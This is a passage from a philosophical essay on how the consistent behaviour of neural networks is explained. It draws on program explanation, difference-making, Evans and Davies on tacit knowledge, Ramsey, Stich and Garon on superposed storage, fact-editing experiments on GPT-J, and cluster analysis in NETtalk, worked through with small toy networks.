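Pettit connects the two approaches. A property makes a difference to an effect if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. So every difference-maker programs for its effect, but a property can program for an effect without making a difference to it.

The four-unit network with its original weights has properties of both kinds. The output unit fires if two or more hidden units are active. Suppose a new context C switches on units 1, 2 and 3. The table covers all 16 possible patterns of activity.

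| Property | Patterns with the property | Patterns without it | Programs for firing? | Makes a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unit active | 11 fire, 4 silent | 1 silent | No | No |
| At least two units active | 11 fire | 5 silent | Yes | Yes |
| At least three units active | 5 fire | 6 fire, 5 silent | Yes | No |

All three properties are present in context C. "At least three units are active" guarantees that the output unit fires, so it programs for the output. But if we silence unit 3, the property is gone and the output unit still fires, because two active units are enough. Someone who explained the output by saying that at least three units were active would say something true but falsely imply that two wouldn't be enough. Likewise, the load of over 600 kilograms on a Tuesday programs for the lift alarm but makes no difference to it, since the same load would have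 set off the alarm on Wednesday.

Pettit replies that the program model is still a "simpler and more straightforward" answer to Kim. On this model, a higher-level property is relevant if its presence ensures that something will produce the effect. We don't have to say what happens when the property is absent, or claim that it is itself a cause. He also thinks it is implausible to call dispositions causes, since solubility, for example, doesn't seem distinct enough from dissolving to cause it.

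The program model is simpler, but it accepts properties that contain irrelevant detail. This matters for explaining consistent behaviour, because we want to know what the contexts must share for the behaviour to continue, and "at least three units are active" is stricter than necessary. The difference-making test rules out such properties, but it requires us to decide which alternative situations to consider. In context A, only units 1 and 2 are on. These particular units make a difference if the alternative is to silence unit 2, because the output unit then stops firing, but not if the alternative is to switch to context B, where units 3 and 4 make it fire instead. Someone explaining a single output might prefer the first comparison. To explain why the network does the same thing in both contexts, we have to compare the contexts, and the property that makes a difference is then that at least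 two units are active.

### What the four kinds of inactive feature can explain

On most of these accounts, a higher-level feature can explain an output that its realisers produce. Jackson and Pettit would call the feature causally relevant, Beebee would say that it informs us about the output's causal history, and List and Menzies would call it a cause if it passes their test. Kim would allow only that it carries information. So a researcher who cites such a feature has to show that it programs for the output, but need not show that it does causal work beyond that of its realisers. If the feature is also meant to explain what the contexts need to have in common, removing it should change the behaviour.

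By-products are different, because nothing that produces the output depends on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* mentions a widely discussed view that our minds couldn't explain our behaviour if they were causally isolated from it. Not everyone accepts this about minds, but it seems right about by-products in a network. Unit 5, the extra hidden unit whose connection to the output had a weight of 0, lets us predict the output but doesn't explain it. List and Menzies's test gives the right result so long as we imagine changing unit 5 directly. If we reason that unit 5 would have been off only if fewer than two of the other units had been on, unit 5 will wrongly seem to make a difference to the output. List and Menzies rule out such reasoning from an effect back to its causes.

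A by-product can be evidence for a cause. A car's odometer reading is good evidence of how far the car has travelled, and that distance helps explain why the engine is worn, but the high reading doesn't explain the wear. This is a problem for the view that explaining an event only requires information about its causal history, since the reading provides that information. The program model avoids the problem because it requires the property to consist in something that produces the effect. The reading consists in the position of some dials, and these don't wear out the engine.

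Huang and Chang's probe could decode the number of shapes from the final layers of their image model. This is evidence that the model had worked out the count, but the count doesn't explain the model's answer if later processing didn't use it. It does explain why the probe succeeded. If a by-product is the same in every context, that suggests some earlier state carries the same information in each. A researcher would still have to find out whether that state also leads to the output. A feature that is only partly a by-product may explain part of the behaviour, in proportion to its effect.

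A backup mechanism in a network doesn't explain an output that the main mechanism produced. But it can explain why the network would still give the right answer if the main mechanism were damaged, just as an emergency generator explains why a hospital's lights would stay on in a power cut. A backup can also help to explain consistency across contexts if the main mechanism fails in some of them, but in those contexts the backup does causal work.

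Backups are also a problem for difference-making. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads had only a small effect, because other heads compensated. By the difference-making test, the main heads would seem to contribute little to an answer they normally help to produce. List and Menzies set aside cases in which one cause pre-empts another, so their account isn't meant to cover this one. Here we need a process explanation of what produced the answer, and a separate explanation of why the answer was so hard to disrupt. For the second, we might cite the higher-level fact that either the main heads or their backups were working. If some of those backups are really counterweights, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, they belong in the process explanation too.

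A stored feature that a model isn't using explains even less about its current output. Whatever allows a model to name the capital of Texas may explain its answers to many questions about Texas without explaining why it now gives "cold" as the opposite of "hot". But if the same weights store both the capital and the antonym, those weights may explain the current answer even though the fact about Texas does not.

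## The demand for a common causal factor

On Jackson and Pettit's account, a shared feature can explain consistent behaviour even if different states produce the output each time. On a stricter view, only a state that is causally active in every instance can explain the pattern. This view grew out of the philosophy of language and goes back to an example that the philosopher Gareth Evans published in 1981.

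Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence is a name followed by a predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while the predicate "F" means bald and "G" means happy. So "aF" means that John is bald.

Suppose Ann has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences one at a time, while Ben has learned what each name and predicate means and how to combine them. They give the same answer about every sentence.

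A theory of what Ann knows needs 100 axioms, or basic statements, one for each sentence. A theory of what Ben knows needs 21: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them. A blog post on Evans's example, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), also describes a theory with 20 axioms, which builds the combining rule into the axiom for each predicate. Its axiom for F is "a name followed by F is true if the person named is bald" instead of "F means bald". All three theories give the 100 sentences the same meanings.

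Ben may be unable to state any of his rules. Evans called this kind of knowledge tacit and distinguished it from belief. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, such as keeping the substance away from children or taking tiny doses to build up resistance. Ben's rule for "F" helps him only to speak and understand the language. Evans suggested that knowing a theory tacitly means having a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. Wright (1986) points out in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that the right theory then depends on the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions. So there is a fact about which theory fits Ann and which fits Ben, even though they give the same answers.

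### Learning, forgetting and revision

Evans thought how people gain and lose a language could be evidence of this hidden structure. Suppose the language acquires an eleventh predicate, "P", and someone tells Ann and Ben that "aP" means that John is tall. Ben can now understand "P" after any of the ten names, so his total rises from 100 sentences to 110, while Ann's rises only to 101 and she still has nine to learn.

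Forgetting also affects them differently. If Ben forgets the name "a", he loses ten sentences. If he then forgets "F" as well, he loses nine more, because "aF" has already gone. After he has forgotten $m$ names and $n$ predicates from the original language, he still understands

$$(10 - m)(10 - n)$$

sentences. That number can be 90 or 81 but never 99. Ann could easily be left with 99, because she can forget "bG" and remember everything else.

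Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea, added revision as a test. Suppose "F" turns out to mean bearded. Ben corrects one rule, which changes the meaning of ten sentences for him. If Ann learns of the mistake from a single sentence, she corrects that sentence and may leave the other nine unchanged. Revision can also distinguish the theory with 21 axioms from the one with 20. Suppose a speaker discovers that putting a name before a predicate denies that the predicate applies. If the speaker has the theory with 21 axioms, correcting its separate combining rule changes all 100 sentences, but with 20 axioms the speaker has to correct each of the ten predicates.

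To show why forgetting alone isn't enough, Davies described a speaker who, like Ann, stores every sentence separately, but in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need two nutrients, one supplied row by row and the other column by column. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker forgets all ten sentences about John, just as Ben would, despite having no rule for "a". Davies's diagnosis was that the nutrient supply isn't sensitive to the information in the cells. Revision distinguishes this speaker from Ben, because correcting one cell changes only one sentence. But *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that a similar story might be possible for revision too.

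The nutrient example also applies to studies that disable parts of a network. If removing one part makes a model fail in every context, that part may contain what the contexts have in common, or it may keep several separate mechanisms running, as the nutrient supply does.

### Causal systematicity

Davies turned the idea into a general definition in 1990. When several transitions from an input to an output all fit some pattern, the process behind them is causally systematic relative to that pattern if they have a common causal explanation that corresponds to it. Davies requires "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. Ben uses the same state, which stores the meaning of "a", to work out the meaning of "aF", "aG" and any other sentence about John. His understanding, unlike Ann's, is therefore causally systematic relative to the pattern of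 being about John.

A process can be systematic relative to one pattern but not another. For example, a speaker with the 20-axiom theory has a common factor for all the sentences containing "F", but no single factor for the way names combine with predicates.

The opposite of a causally systematic process is a look-up table, which lists every input with its output beside it. Ann's memory works like this. The entries in a look-up table share a search procedure, but that procedure works the same way whatever an entry says, so it doesn't correspond to any particular pattern among the entries.

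Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks, which represent each item by activity across many units, in the same class as look-up tables. This seems wrong, since a trained network, unlike a look-up table, can often handle new inputs. Schröder proposes a modified definition. He also argues that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without being causally efficacious, which brings him closer to Jackson and Pettit than to Davies.

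### Budding on language models

Davies thought that distributed networks could not have tacit knowledge. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) accepts most of his account but argues that language models can meet its conditions. Besides causal systematicity, Davies required that the inputs and outputs have meanings, which is easy to grant for text. He also required inputs with similar meanings to share some physical property that makes the system process them in the same way. A distributed network seems to lack such a property. For example, it may represent "coffee" by one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and by a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee".

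Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and this may be enough to send similar inputs through the same mechanism. A common factor is therefore possible without an identical trigger. But a network can treat two similar inputs very differently, so we need experiments to find out whether the common factor exists.

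Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. To find where the model stored a fact, they corrupted its activations until it could no longer give the right answer, then restored them bit by bit until the answer came back. This pointed to certain multi-layer perceptrons in the middle layers. The researchers then changed the weights of one of these so that the model associated the name "Eiffel Tower" with Rome instead of Paris. After edits like this, the model usually gave the new answer to reworded prompts as well, and its other answers mostly stayed the same. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower.

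If each fact had its own common factor, an edit would carry over to every rewording and leave every unrelated answer unchanged. The measured rates for both were high but below 100 per cent. Budding concludes that the edited component works as "a kind of causal common factor" and calls the evidence preliminary.

A 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues also weakens the evidence. Budding reports that when they repeated the work, edits in other places were about as effective as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. So a successful edit may show only that all the prompts pass through the edited place, where new information can override the original fact even if the model stored it elsewhere, possibly in several places at once.

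The edit takes effect at the last word of the name "Eiffel Tower", and a reworded prompt can still contain that name. An English list of opposites and a French one may share no words. The edit's success on reworded prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a common factor across languages or formats.

Budding also uses interventions to answer an old worry about unconscious rules. Noam Chomsky had explained how people use language by rules of grammar that they follow but can't state. In 1970, W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit what people say, and asked what makes it true that a speaker is following one set rather than another if the speaker can't state any of them. Budding answers that different sets of rules can imply different causal structures, and that interventions can distinguish a common factor from a set of memorised answers.

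The demand for a common causal factor answers Quine whenever the competing rules predict different results from some intervention, but not when two descriptions fit the same causal structure. Wright raised a doubt of this kind about Evans's speakers. A state that Ben uses for every sentence containing "a" might be a response to the word's form, and the causal structure alone wouldn't show that the state concerns John. A researcher who finds a common factor in a network still has to find out what information it carries.

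### Clark's reply

Davies argued in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991) that neural networks are in tension with our everyday view of ourselves as thinkers. Stich (1994) explains the argument in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, while reviewing a book by the philosopher Andy Clark. According to Davies, saying that someone has a concept implies that a common mechanism is involved in all the ways they use it. If the brain turned out to be a network with no such mechanisms, it would seem to follow that nobody has any concepts.

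Clark denies that we imply this. In his view, having a concept is an overall skill, which may depend on "computationally disunified subskills". For example, someone who has the concept of a dog can recognise one by sight, tell a bark from a miaow and understand a sign that says "No dogs". A different mechanism might be responsible for each of these abilities, and they might have nothing in common except that we find it useful to group them together when we describe what people know.

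Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, imagines a complex machine that deals with rocks and explosive mines so well, and in so many ways, that we would say it knows what a mine is. The machine contains many small networks, or "mini-experts", each handling a fragment of the task that we would never have thought to separate out. Clark mentions the curiously specific deficits that brain damage often causes as partial evidence that people might be like this. These deficits suggest that the brain divides up its work in unexpected ways, but two abilities might still share some mechanism even if damage can impair one without the other.

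A standard objection to views like Clark's is that a robot controlled by an enormous look-up table might have the same overall skill. Clark doesn't want to credit the robot with concepts. He could have excluded it by requiring a common mechanism, but he adds two other conditions instead. Anyone who has a concept must be able to judge that they have misapplied it, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich finds this implausible, because his cat probably can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, yet his family would insist that it has beliefs. He also argues that philosophers can't settle what ordinary people mean by "belief" or "concept" by reflection alone. This is a problem for Davies too, whose argument starts from what we ordinarily mean.

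Clark could be right about what we mean by "concept" without having explained anyone's consistent behaviour. If I learn that a child has the concept of a dog, I can expect the right response to a bark, a picture or a sign. But if the abilities behind those responses have nothing in common except that they produce the right responses, calling them a single skill only restates that the child gets things right in many contexts. Clark might accept this, since he aimed to defend our everyday talk about concepts and beliefs, and he thinks such talk needn't pick out straightforward causes.

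### Two networks with the same outputs

Two small networks make it easier to compare Davies's view with Clark's. Each produces the same output in three contexts, A, B and C, which we can think of as English, French and multiple choice. Each context sends a signal of 1 into the network. A positive output is the right answer, a negative output is the opposite answer, and zero is no answer.

In the hub network, the signals from all three contexts go to the same hidden unit, which passes its activity to the output. If $u_A$ is the weight from context A to the hidden unit and $v$ is the weight from the hidden unit to the output, the output in context A is

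$$y_A = u_A v.$$

The outputs in B and C are $u_B v$ and $u_C v$. In the separate network, each context has its own hidden unit and outgoing weight, so $y_A = u_A v_A$, and likewise for B and C. All the weights start at 1, so both networks output 1 in every context.

Clark's view lets us ascribe the same simple skill to both networks, although neither is nearly complex enough to have a concept. On Davies's view, only the hub network's consistency has a common causal explanation. We can't tell which network is which from the outputs alone, but we can by making the changes listed in the table.

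| Change | Hub network's outputs in A, B, C | Separate network's outputs in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Silence the hidden unit that A uses | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Change the outgoing weight that A uses to −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1, 1, 1 |
| Train for one step to weaken the output in A | 0.81, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.81, 1, 1 |

The first two changes correspond to forgetting and revision, and the last is a simple case of learning. Suppose we use backpropagation to train A's output towards 0, with an error of $\frac{1}{2}y_A^2$ and a step size of 0.1. In each network, one step lowers both weights on A's route from 1 to 0.9, so A's output falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the hub network, one of those weights is also on the routes for B and C, so their outputs fall to 0.9 even though neither was trained.

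In the hub network, training in A carries over only partly to B and C, because some of the change is in A's own connection to the hidden unit. If training continues until A's output is 0.25, both weights on its route will be 0.5, and the outputs in B and C will be 0.5. So if training a model in one context produces a smaller change in the others, the contexts may still have a common factor.

Anyone who claims that a network has a common causal factor therefore makes the risky prediction that damage and corrections in one context will spread to the others. Someone who ascribes only an overall skill predicts the right outputs in all three contexts, which both networks produce. Clark's view is compatible with either column of the table. If the subskills are disunified, we should expect failures in one context at a time, as in the separate network.

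Davies's view explains less about the separate network. It gives three explanations, one for each context, but not the reason the three mechanisms agree. Their training might explain this, if it rewarded the same answer in every context. Jackson and Pettit could also cite a shared feature, as they could for the four-unit network. In every context some hidden unit is active, and with these weights that ensures a positive output.

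A small addition to the separate network shows that a common factor isn't always enough either. Suppose a volume control, $g$, multiplies the final output, so that $y_A = g u_A v_A$ in context A, and similarly in B and C. Setting $g$ to 0 makes the output 0 in all three contexts, and setting it to −1 reverses all three answers. If backpropagation can adjust $g$, training in A will weaken B and C as well. Changes to $g$ spread across contexts just as changes to the hub do. This includes the revision that was supposed to expose Davies's nutrient supply.

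The volume control $g$ helps to produce every output, but it doesn't explain why the three answers are the same. If $v_B$ alone were −1, the network would give the opposite answer in B while $g$ stayed at 1. In the hub network, the hidden unit's activity and outgoing weight determine the output, whatever the context. Knowing $g$ isn't enough to work out the output of the volume-control network, because that output also depends on weights specific to each context.

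This fits Davies's requirement that the common explanation correspond to the pattern. Budding similarly requires that a common factor for one type of output play no part in others, which would rule out $g$ if the network had other tasks and $g$ affected them too. An experimenter could also try to replace one answer with another specific one, as in the swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A factor that acts only as a volume control can strengthen, weaken or reverse an answer, but it can't select a new one. If the same replacement at the same place worked in English, French and multiple choice, that would be much better evidence of a common factor than if the same damage disrupted all three.

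## Stored information that is superposed in the same weights

In the hub network and the separate network, each connection had one job, so it was easy to tell which weights had produced an answer. Connections in trained networks rarely have only one job. The same weights may help a model to name the capital of Texas and to find the opposite of "hot". If those weights are at work whichever question the model is answering, it isn't clear what it would mean for one stored item to produce the answer while the other did nothing. But if we say that a model is consistent because it uses the same stored fact in English, in French and in multiple choice, we are assuming that using a fact differs from merely having it.

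### Distributed and superposed storage

An item's storage is distributed if it is spread across many weights or units. It is superposed if the same weights or units also store other items.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, mention a case where information is spread out but not superposed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many addresses in a computer's memory, but someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence and leave the rest of the text untouched. In a mono record of a violin and a piano, by contrast, a single groove carries both instruments along its whole length, so nobody could remove the piano by cutting out part of the groove.

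Not everyone separates distribution from superposition. Tim van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), makes superposition the essence of distribution, so by its definition the scattered sentence wouldn't count as distributed. Clark separates the two in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) and thinks superposition is what makes these networks distinctive, since conventional programs can also break a concept into many small features. Separating them is more useful here, because spreading an item over many parts doesn't by itself make it hard to tell when a system is using it.

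Activations can be superposed as well as weights. Suppose a network has to represent 16 coloured shapes, made from four colours and four shapes. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several codes for tasks like this. With one unit for each coloured shape, the network needs 16 units. With one for each colour and one for each shape, it needs eight. A red square then switches on two units, so its representation is distributed, but the "red" unit still stands only for red. Four units are enough if each coloured shape has its own pattern of on and off units, because there are $2^4 = 16$ patterns. Each unit is then on for eight of the 16 coloured shapes and has no simple meaning.

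This last code is fully superposed. Olah points out that four units can represent 16 items if only one item is ever present, but only four features if those features can occur in any combination.

### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills" and "Fish have fleas". Each proposition was a string of 16 ones and zeros. The first eight digits stood for the animal and the last eight for what it has, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111.

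The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The hidden and output units also had biases, which are constants added to each unit's input, so training adjusted five more numbers. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

Network A also gave the right answers about some propositions that weren't in its training. It accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". The codes for cats, dogs and fish overlap equally, so the network presumably learned from the other propositions that cats are more like dogs than like fish. This makes it difficult to count the items in the network, because it answers as if it had stored the fact that cats have legs, even though it was never trained on it.

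Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, an older kind of model, each proposition has its own node, so adding a proposition means adding a node and its links without changing the rest. But the differences between Networks A and B were "many and widespread", and no part of Network B corresponded to the new proposition.

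Network B was trained from scratch rather than by adding a proposition to Network A, so this comparison shows less than it seems to. Networks that start from different random weights can end up with different weights even if they learn the same propositions. Some of the differences between A and B may therefore be unrelated to the added proposition about fish eggs. A better test would start from Network A and look for the smallest change that adds the new proposition and preserves the other 16.

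### The argument from superposed storage

Ramsey and colleagues were interested in human memory. They concluded that if it works like Network A, people have no beliefs. The causal part of their argument doesn't depend on that conclusion, and it would apply to any stored item:

1. Everyday explanations assume that beliefs have "propositional modularity". A belief is functionally discrete, which means that someone can gain or lose it on its own. It is also about something, and it helps to cause other beliefs and behaviour.
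2. If beliefs are like this, it normally makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a part in a particular inference, and there is normally an answer.
3. In Network A, each weight, bias and hidden unit helps to store many propositions, and many of them contribute to every answer.
4. So no separate part or state of the network represents one proposition alone.
5. So nothing settles whether a particular stored proposition was active when the network produced an answer.

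To illustrate discreteness, they imagine that Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Their example of an inference concerns Inspector Clouseau, who is questioning a butler. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both. We ordinarily assume that one of these possibilities is what happened, even if nobody ever finds out which.

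Ramsey and colleagues consider two places in the network where such a fact might be. One is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. Each proposition has its own pattern, and when Network A judges "Dogs have fur", the four units have the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. But a pattern lasts only while the network is processing that proposition, whereas Clouseau has believed for some time that the hotel is closed. The other is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues can't see how one could be causally active while another was not.

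Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that many networks have no separate part for each proposition, but denies that this prevents a stored proposition from having effects. It would do so only if a proposition needed its own part to be a cause, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that. Egan compares the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even though the complex of chemical structures that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. This seems enough to show that the fifth claim doesn't follow from the fourth, but it doesn't tell us what would determine which item was active in a particular network.

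### A memory with two weights

We can work out an answer by hand for a very small memory with two inputs, each connected by a weight to a single output. The question "Is the train out of service?" has the code $(1, 1)$, and "Is the hotel closed?" has the code $(1, -1)$. The memory multiplies each number in a question's code by the matching weight and adds the results to get the output. An output above 1 means yes.

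Suppose the weights are 3 and 1. The output is $3 + 1 = 4$ for the train and $3 - 1 = 2$ for the hotel, so the memory answers yes to both. Neither weight belongs to one item alone, but we can write the pair of weights as the sum of two contributions:

$$(3, 1) = \underbrace{(2, 2)}_{\text{train}} + \underbrace{(1, -1)}_{\text{hotel}}.$$

Subtracting a contribution removes that item.

| State of the memory | Weights | Output for the train | Output for the hotel |
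|---|---|---|---|
| Both items stored | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hotel item removed | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Train item removed | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 |
| First weight silenced | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

Silencing the first weight loses both answers, as expected from superposed storage. But removing the hotel item changes both weights and leaves the output for the train at exactly 4. So this memory can lose one item and nothing else, as Henry's did, even though neither item has its own weight.

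It also makes sense to ask whether the hotel item helped with the answer about the train. It made no difference, because it added 1 through the first weight and subtracted 1 through the second. Both weights affected the answer, but the answer depended on only one of the two items they store.

This works because the two codes don't interfere with each other. Suppose we add a third question, whether the road is flooded, with the code $(1, 0)$. The output is 3, which means yes, although nobody stored anything about the road. The new code is halfway between the other two, so its output is always the average of theirs. If the outputs for the train and the hotel are both above 1, the output for the road must be too, so no change to the weights could remove the yes for the road and keep it for the other two. Whether we can isolate a superposed item therefore depends on how its code is related to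 the others.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described the same possibility for Network B. The weight settings that give the right answer to all 17 propositions form a region inside a larger one, which contains all the settings that give the right answer to the first 16. If the weights moved out of the smaller region but stayed in the larger one, the network would lose "Fish have eggs" and keep the rest. Smolensky accepted, however, that having weights in a certain region isn't one of the causes inside the network. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, having weights in the smaller region programs for the right answer, since any weights there would produce it. But this explains little, because we define the region by the answer, much as we define fragility by breaking.

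### Clark's test and Inspector Clouseau

Clark thought we could identify the active belief without finding a separate part for it. In *Radical Ascent* (1991), he proposed that a belief causes an action if the person wouldn't have performed the action without the belief. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999. He wouldn't have dialled if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. So his belief about the crash caused the call and his belief about cats didn't, even if his brain stores both in the same connections. This is a simple form of the difference-making idea, and it gives the right result for the two-weight memory's output for the question about the train.

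In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objects that Clark's test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train led him to infer that the butler was lying, and his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. In that case, the belief about the train wasn't a cause by Clark's test, even though we supposed that it produced the conclusion.

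The objection succeeds against the test as Clark stated it, but it would also succeed if the beliefs were stored separately. Suppose Clouseau wrote his two beliefs on separate index cards and read only the card about the train. Without that card, he might still have read the other one and reached the same conclusion. But we could watch which card he picked up. We need to know whether anything in a superposed memory could similarly show which belief he used.

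The two-weight memory can show how. Imagine that a detective program queries it about one item at a time and concludes that the butler is lying as soon as it gets an output above 1. It queries the memory about the train, gets 4 and stops. If we remove the train item and run the program again, the train query returns 0, so the program tries the hotel, gets 2 and reaches the same conclusion. The conclusion doesn't depend on the train item, as Stich says. But we can still tell which item the program used in the first run, because it never gave the memory the code for the hotel.

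The program could also combine both questions by adding the two codes, which gives $(2, 0)$. The output is then 6, of which the train item supplies 4 and the hotel item 2. Either would have been enough alone. This matches the possibility that Clouseau relied on both beliefs. The stored weights are 3 and 1 in all these cases, so only the activity distinguishes them.

Ramsey and colleagues didn't look for memories in a network's activity because activity doesn't last. That is a good reason not to identify a memory with a pattern of activity, but we can still consider activity when asking which memory was used on a particular occasion, since the occasion doesn't last either. Their network couldn't have shown this because it judges each proposition in a single pass and never retrieves one proposition on the way to another.

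### Two replies that use stored information as a cause

The philosopher Daniel Haybron developed Clark's idea in 2000. He defended explaining what a network does by citing some of the information it stores and not the rest. He thought that distribution poses no problem for such explanations and that any problem must come from superposition. The scattered sentence in the word processor supports this view. He then offered a "proto-account" of causation in networks, intended to show that superposition isn't an obstacle either. However, any account that relies on Clark's counterfactual will have trouble with Clouseau unless it also includes the steps by which the system reached its conclusion.

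Haybron also argued that explanations of this kind, which pick out one stored item, are informative. At least some of them tell us something new. For example, the claim that Network A accepted "Cats have legs" partly because it had learned that dogs have legs could be false. We could test it by training a set of networks without "Dogs have legs" and checking how many still accepted "Cats have legs". The claim that Network A accepted "Dogs have fur" because it stores the information that dogs have fur tells us little, since our only reason for thinking that it stores the information is that it accepts the proposition.

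Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel had made a more direct attack in 1994, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and connections that store one item are active, every other item stored in them is active too. They offered a network of their own as a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* draws the lesson that a sophisticated enough analysis can pick out the stored information that is causally relevant.

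Ramsey argued in reply that no feature of their network was both causally discrete and truly distributed. One could raise a similar objection about the two-weight memory. The weights are real parts of it, but they don't separate the items. The contributions $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ do, but perhaps they exist only in our description of it, since the first weight is 3 and nothing in the memory marks it as 2 plus 1.

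This is a fair point about the contributions, but the difference between the items doesn't depend on how we write the number 3. Changing the weights from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2 removes the answer about the hotel and leaves the answer about the train unchanged. Ramsey can still maintain that the process that produced the answer consisted of two multiplications and an addition, none of which belongs to one item. If "active" means being a separate step in that process, neither item was active by itself. If it means that the answer depended on the item, the train item was active and the hotel item wasn't. The claim that nothing settles which item was active is true only in the first sense.

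### Changing one fact in a language model

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their argument would be seriously threatened if networks stored propositions in a discrete but hidden way, but they thought their critics had to show that this was likely. Experiments that edit facts in language models provide some evidence, but it is mixed.

Kevin Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The question for Davies was whether the change carried over to reworded prompts, but for Ramsey and colleagues it is whether the model's other facts survived. Some of those facts should change with the edit. Egan points out that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. Similarly, a model edited to place the tower in Rome should give different answers about what a visitor would see nearby. But the edit would fail if it also changed where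 the model places the Louvre.

GPT-J's other answers mostly stayed the same after such edits, so its facts seem to be largely discrete, in the sense that someone can change one without changing unrelated ones. This doesn't show that each fact has its own weights. Removing the hotel item from the two-weight memory changed both weights, yet the other answer didn't change.

The edits may not even have reached the original facts. Results from Peter Hase and colleagues suggest that a new fact might override an old one that is still in the weights. If so, the experimenter has controlled the model's answer without isolating the stored item that used to produce it. To show that they had isolated it, they would need to remove the item and find that the model could no longer answer, or could only guess, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

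Even a perfect edit would only be evidence about storage. It would show that Clouseau could lose his belief about the train and keep his belief about the hotel, but not which of them he relied on when he accused the butler. To find out which information a model uses, we need to look at its activity while it is answering, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the Dallas example. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer, so the model's answer on that occasion depended partly on the information that Dallas is in Texas, whatever else was stored in the weights that produced those features. The model also used the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the case is most like the one in which Clouseau relies on both beliefs.

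Ramsey and colleagues could say that such a model is outside the scope of their argument, which they limited to networks whose hidden units have no straightforward meaning. Single units in a language model often have no such meaning, but the Texas features show that a pattern across many units can have one. When stored information appears as a recognisable step like this, there is a fact about which item the model used. If a model goes from question to answer without such a step, as Network A does, we may be able to find out only which items the answer depended on.

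## Cluster structure shared by networks with different weights

Network A and Network B gave the same answers about 16 propositions, although training had left them with very different weights. This raises the question of what the two networks share that could explain their agreement, much like the question about a single network that behaves consistently in several contexts. One suggestion is that their hidden units group the inputs in the same way, so that inputs that produce similar patterns of activity in one network also produce similar patterns in the other.

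### How cluster analysis works

In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce English text. It took in seven letters at a time and produced a code for the sound of the middle one, which a speech synthesiser could play. It had 80 hidden units between its input and output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its speech changed during training from random noise to babble, then to double-talk made of English-like sounds, and finally to a fairly good reading, even of text that wasn't in the training set.

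To find out what the hidden units were doing, Sejnowski and Rosenberg used cluster analysis, which works roughly as follows:

1. Keep the trained network's weights fixed, run it on many inputs and record the hidden units' activations each time.
2. Average the records for each kind of input, such as every "c" that sounds like "k".
3. Treat each average as a point in a space with one dimension for each hidden unit, and measure the distance between every two points, $d(h, h') = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - h'_i)^2}$.
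4. Join the closest points into pairs, then join the closest pairs into larger groups, and continue until everything belongs to a single tree.

The broadest division in NETtalk's tree was between vowels and consonants, and the smaller branches matched finer categories of sound. Nobody had labelled the letters as vowels or consonants, but the output code described sounds by features such as voicing and vowel height, so the training gave the network some help with the distinction.

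Two tiny networks show how the same cluster tree can come from different weights. Each has two hidden units and classifies four letters, giving a positive output for a vowel and a negative output for a consonant. Network P's output is the activation of its first hidden unit minus 0.5, and network Q's is 0.5 minus the activation of its second hidden unit.

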